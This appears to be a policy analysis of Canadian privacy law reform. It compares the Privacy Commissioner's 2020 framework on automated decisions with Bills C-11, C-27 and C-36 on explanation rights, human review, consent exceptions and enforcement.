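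Cofone (2026) later proposed a more demanding form of human review for the public sector in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, a response to a federal review of the Privacy Act, which covers government departments. The government had proposed rights to an explanation and to human review, with the human review meant mainly for checking and correcting personal data. Cofone called this too narrow and argued that the reviewer should also ask whether the system had treated the person fairly, and should report any pattern of errors affecting a protected group to the institution's privacy officer. Human oversight before a decision would not replace review afterwards.

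Cofone also wanted the right to an explanation to begin earlier, when a system produces an inference. The right would apply whenever a system's prediction or recommendation "materially influences a consequential decision", even if an official formally makes the decision. The white paper gives the example of a caseworker who almost always accepts a model's risk score for a benefit application, so the real decision happens at the scoring stage. It cites the SCHUFA ruling in support.

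For a private lender, this would be a better rule than the one Cofone proposed in 2020, because it covers the signed refusal but not the shopper's coupon. It would also make it easier to require an explanation from a credit bureau that supplies the score.

### The burden on individuals

Even if the explanation is good and the reviewer is capable, the applicant must still realize that he has the right, ask for the explanation, understand it and argue his case. Cofone admitted in 2020 that this was a heavy burden, and hoped that notice and clear explanations would lighten it. Kak and Richardson thought that governments should look for ways to publish such information without waiting for requests.

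In the 2026 white paper, Cofone partly addresses this by proposing that government notices state the categories of data used, whether the decision was fully automated or substantially AI-assisted, the main factors, and the person's rights to an explanation and a review. For decisions about matters such as benefits or immigration status, people would have to receive the notice before the system processed the data. If lenders had to do the same, the applicant would know a good deal before making any request.

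Cofone expects that mainly people with bad and unexpected results will ask for a review, and that a large number of requests will be a sign of a faulty system. But a small number is not good evidence that a system works, since people may not know their rights or may give up. The white paper accepts that individual rights cannot remedy harms that no individual can see, and recommends that institutions test a system's error rates across different groups before they use it.

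Robodebt, Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, shows what can happen without such checks. It matched tax records with welfare records and sent incorrect debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. A Royal Commission later found that the government could have detected the errors at the design stage, before anyone had to contest a notice.

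## How much of this reached Bills C-11, C-27 and C-36?

Since 2020 the Canadian government has introduced three bills to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. Bills C-11 and C-27 died before passing, and Bill C-36 was still before Parliament in September 2026. The table compares the framework with each bill as introduced. The wording of the two later bills comes from the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022) and *Bill C-36* (2026).

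| | Framework (2020) | Bill C-11 (2020) | Bill C-27 (2022) | Bill C-36 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions covered | Any that involve automated means, even if a human takes part | Any made with technology that assists or replaces human judgment | Same as C-11 | Same as C-11 |
| Explanation on request | Yes | Yes | Only if the decision could have a "significant impact" | Only if it could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" |
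| Right to contest | Yes, before a human | No | No | Written representations to an employee able to review the decision |
| Status of privacy | A human right, in the preamble and purpose clause | A "right of privacy", beside the needs of organizations | Same, with a preamble on "privacy interests" | A "fundamental right of privacy", beside the needs of organizations |
| Main exceptions to consent | Internal research; compatible purposes; legitimate commercial interests | Internal research; listed business activities, including some where consent is impracticable; socially beneficial purposes | Internal research; listed business activities; legitimate interest; socially beneficial purposes | Internal research; listed business activities; a wider legitimate interest |
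| Who may order and fine | The Privacy Commissioner | The Commissioner orders; a tribunal fines | Same as C-11 | A new digital commission |
| Result for the loan applicant | An explanation and a second look by a human | An explanation | An explanation | An explanation and a chance to ask for a review in writing |

All three bills would have covered the loan applicant even though an employee signed his refusal, because the lender's model assisted that employee's judgment.

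### Bill C-11

Navdeep Bains, then the innovation minister, introduced Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020, five days after the Commissioner published the framework. Its Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have required a company to explain, on request, any prediction, recommendation or decision about a person that it had made with an automated system. PIPEDA does not expressly require this.

The loan applicant could therefore have learned why the lender refused him. He could also have had the other man's missed payment removed from his record. But the lender would not have had to hear his case or reconsider his application.

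In May 2021, Therrien asked Parliament to amend Bill C-11 to include a right to contest automated decisions. He also repeated the 2020 proposals for traceable records and proactive inspections. The bill allowed audits only when the Commissioner had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the law.

Therrien's criticism went well beyond automated decisions. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's submission, he called the bill "a step back overall" from the existing law, PIPEDA. Under PIPEDA, consent is valid only if people can reasonably be expected to understand what they are agreeing to. The bill listed facts that companies had to disclose but dropped this test. It also dropped the duty to specify purposes explicitly, so a company could have asked for consent to something as vague as "improving your consumer experience".

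Therrien supported new exceptions to consent, but objected that the bill did not make companies more accountable in return. He particularly wanted Parliament to remove an exception for cases where getting consent was impracticable, because he thought the exception would make the consent rule "completely hollow".

Therrien's other main complaint was about enforcement. The bill would have let the Commissioner issue orders but only recommend fines, leaving a new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal to decide whether to impose them. Few violations could have led to such a fine. A company that misused an exception to consent, for example, would have faced only a criminal penalty, and only after disobeying an order. Therrien expected this process to take seven years on average and thought his amendments would cut it to less than two. He also expected companies to fight cases rather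 than settle them, because the Tribunal would have added another appeal before the courts.

Therrien called Bill C-11 "a step back overall", which was harsh given that the bill would have let the Commissioner issue orders. He had good grounds for this on consent, where the bill removed protections that PIPEDA already had. But on automated decisions, the bill would have improved on PIPEDA by giving people a right to an explanation, even without a right to contest the decision.

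According to the Parliament of Canada's *C-11* (2020), members last debated the bill on 19 April 2021. It was still at second reading, the stage for debating a bill's principles, when Parliament was dissolved on 15 August and the bill lapsed.

### Bill C-27

Bill C-27, which the government introduced on 16 June 2022, revived the CPPA but required an explanation only where an automated decision could have a "significant impact" on the person. The loan refusal would easily have met this condition. The lender would also have had to give the applicant a more specific explanation, including the type of information it used, the source of that information, and the reasons or principal factors behind the refusal, but he still could not have contested the decision.

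The "significant impact" condition on the duty to explain excluded people who wanted to know why a website had shown them a particular advertisement or news story. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's April 2023 submission, Philippe Dufresne asked Parliament to remove that condition. He accepted it for the general account of automated systems that companies would have to publish.

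Dufresne also wanted the bill to mention profiling explicitly, as European, Californian and Quebec law do. He warned that data brokers might otherwise escape the duty, although most people do not know that these companies sell information about them. This was a good argument because a broker's profile can affect someone even if the broker never makes a decision about them. His case against the condition was weaker, because without any threshold the duty would extend to matters as trivial as the shopper's coupon. Parliament could instead have specifically required companies to explain advertising and news feeds.

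By then the right to contest had become a low priority for the office. It was not among Dufresne's fifteen key recommendations and appeared only in an appendix of earlier requests that Parliament could consider to improve the bill further. According to openparliament.ca, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, a Bloc Québécois member, asked in committee whom consumers should turn to if they wanted to contest an automated decision. Under the bill, they could have complained to the Commissioner if they were not given an explanation, but no one would have had to reconsider the decision.

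Bill C-27 also contained a separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output from "high-impact" AI systems, and a minister could have demanded their records. The Act would have prohibited making an AI system available if its use caused serious harm. A lender might have had to check its model for bias, but an applicant it rejected could not have used the Act to challenge the decision. Dufresne pointed out that the Act's definition of harm did not include harm to privacy.

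The bill's English preamble referred to privacy "interests", while the French version referred to a right. Dufresne wanted both versions, and the CPPA's purpose clause, to recognize privacy as a "fundamental right". He also pointed out that the preamble belonged to the bill as a whole and would not appear in the CPPA once the bill passed.

The government later came to support recognizing a fundamental right to privacy. In September 2023 the minister told the House industry committee that the government would consider this and other amendments, according to a letter from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). The committee had not finished its work when the session of Parliament ended on 6 January 2025, so the whole bill died, including the AI act.

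### Bill C-36

Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (PPCDA), and it contains no separate AI act.

Under the PPCDA, the loan applicant would send the lender a written request. The lender would normally have 30 days to answer, and could extend this by up to 30 more. As in Bill C-27, it would have to tell him what type of information it used, where that information came from, and the reasons or principal factors behind the decision. He could then make written representations to an employee "who is able to review" the decision.

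This is close to the right to contest that the Commissioner proposed in 2020. It is better in one respect, because the Commissioner's framework did not require the reviewer to have any particular power. But the bill does not expressly require the employee to reply, give reasons or correct a bad decision.

The bill would also help when a lender had bought the applicant's score from a credit bureau. The duty to explain covers any organization that uses an automated system to make a prediction about someone, if the prediction could have a serious enough effect. On a plain reading, the bureau would have to explain the score, which the framework did not require.

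The bill takes its threshold, a "legal or similarly significant effect", from the GDPR. Sookman (2022), in *CPPA problems and criticisms automated decision making*, quotes the British privacy regulator's explanation that a similarly significant effect has "an equivalent impact on an individual's circumstances, behaviour or choices". A refused loan should qualify. The law firm Gowling WLG considers this threshold higher than "significant impact", so the government moved further from what Dufresne had requested. It also did not add profiling.

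A company may still refuse access to personal information if access would reveal confidential commercial information, such as trade secrets. This exemption does not mention explanations, but the bill's definition of personal information includes inferences, as the framework had recommended, so a lender might argue that it can withhold the applicant's score.

A bigger weakness is that a lender could ignore every first request for an explanation without risking a penalty, and many applicants would probably then give up. The bill allows penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, but only for certain violations, and failing to explain a decision is not one of them. The applicant would have to complain to the regulator, which could order the lender to answer. If the lender challenged the order, lost and then knowingly disobeyed it, a court could fine it up to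 $25 million or 5% of global revenue. The applicant could also sue for any loss once the finding against the lender was final.

### Rights and exceptions in Bill C-36

The purpose clause of Bill C-36 recognizes a "fundamental right of privacy", but it also keeps PIPEDA's reference to the needs of organizations. Therrien had wanted privacy to prevail when the two conflict. The clause does not settle which should, although courts may give the word "fundamental" some weight. *Bill C-36* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, describes the new law as balancing individuals' interests with organizations' needs. The regulator would also have to consider economic growth, competition and innovation where relevant.

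The exceptions to consent are a mixture of stricter and looser rules. A company could rely on a legitimate interest only if:

- its interest outweighed any foreseeable harm to the person;
- a reasonable person would expect the use;
- it did not intend to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.

It would also have to carry out a privacy impact assessment first. The supermarket that wanted to predict pregnancies and send customers offers would fail the last condition, whereas the framework would have subjected its plan to a balancing test. Gowling WLG reads the bill as effectively requiring express consent for targeted advertising and personalized pricing.

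On the other hand, the company would not have to de-identify the data before relying on a legitimate interest, and it could disclose the data as well as use it. Bill C-27 had not allowed such disclosure.

The exception for internal research requires de-identification but not an impact assessment. The supermarket could use it to train its milk model, subject to a general rule that a reasonable person must consider the use appropriate. One factor in that rule is whether a less intrusive method would work as well, so the chain might have to explain why weekly sales totals were not enough. None of the three bills included the framework's exception for compatible purposes.

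### The Privacy Commissioner's lost role

Bill C-36 creates the powers to issue orders and fines that the Privacy Commissioner had requested in the framework, but gives them to another body, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. The Privacy Commissioner would continue to oversee only the Privacy Act, which covers the public sector.

Cabinet would appoint the new commission's five members and choose one of them as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. That person would investigate companies and could send them notices of a proposed order or penalty. A company or complainant could ask the rest of the commission to review the notice, and could then appeal to the Federal Court. There would be no separate tribunal. Therrien had argued in 2021 that a regulator could be fair without one if it separated its investigators from its adjudicators. The new commission would do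 roughly this, though Therrien was describing how his own office could work.

The Government of Canada (2026) argues that a single body for privacy and online safety would make the rules more coherent, especially on subjects such as age checks and synthetic content. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*, calls the change "a serious downgrade in independence". Cabinet alone would choose the new commissioner, whereas both houses of Parliament approve the Privacy Commissioner, who reports directly to them. Geist knows of no comparable democracy that makes its online harms regulator responsible for private-sector privacy. Britain and Australia each have two regulators that coordinate where their work overlaps.

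The new commission would have some protection from political pressure, because Cabinet could remove its members only for cause. But the government's argument about coherence applies to only a small part of privacy law. As Geist points out, the law also governs banks, insurers and shops, and matters such as a refused loan are unrelated to online safety.

The new regulator also could not carry out the proactive inspections that the framework relied on, because, as in the earlier bills, it would need reasonable grounds before an audit. But it could make a company under audit pay for a report by an approved third party, which partly revives the outside audits that the Commissioner proposed in January 2020 and later dropped. Companies would also have to publish a description of any activity for which they claimed a legitimate interest, so outsiders would have some chance of noticing abuse.

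The new arrangement depends on a second bill, C-34, which would establish the commission. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) shows no second-reading debate before the summer break, and Gowling WLG expected second reading to begin after members returned on 21 September.

### Did the Commissioner influence the bills?

The framework came too late to shape Bill C-11. Officials could have read the Commissioner's proposals of January 2020, but they also had the government's own work to draw on. Its 2019 reform paper, *Strengthening Privacy for the Digital Age*, had already proposed that companies tell people about automated decisions and the factors behind them. The bill's definition of an automated decision system closely follows the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), which sets rules for federal departments. So although the framework and the bill both cover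 decisions made partly by humans, one may not have influenced the other.

Foreign and provincial laws explain other similarities. McCarthy Tétrault's *Using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making* describes the GDPR as one of the first explicit attempts to regulate automated decisions through privacy law, followed by the CPPA and Quebec's Bill 64. Bill C-36's provision for written representations is very close to Quebec's rule. Its requirements for the contents of explanations are also very close to Quebec's, which cover "the reasons, principal factors and parameters" (Torys, 2022). The Commissioner had also borrowed from the GDPR and Bill 64, so similarities between the framework and Bill C-36 are weak evidence that the framework influenced the bill.

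There is better evidence that the office's later submissions had an effect. Bill C-27 dropped the impracticability exception that Therrien had attacked and made more violations subject to fines. Dufresne acknowledged that the bill addressed concerns "raised by this Office and others". Bill C-36 went further, with fines for inappropriate uses of data and no tribunal, both of which he had suggested. In the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne was pleased to see "many of my recommendations reflected", including the fundamental right to privacy, impact assessments and stronger enforcement. He said only that he noted the loss of his own powers over business.

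The recognition of privacy as a fundamental right is the most convincing case of influence. Dufresne proposed specific wording for the purpose clause in 2023, the government offered an amendment later that year, and Bill C-36 contains almost the same words. But civil society groups and the House ethics committee had also asked for this recognition.

The office had much less success with explanations. In both 2020 and 2023, it asked for a broad duty to explain, but each new bill set a higher threshold for that duty than the last.
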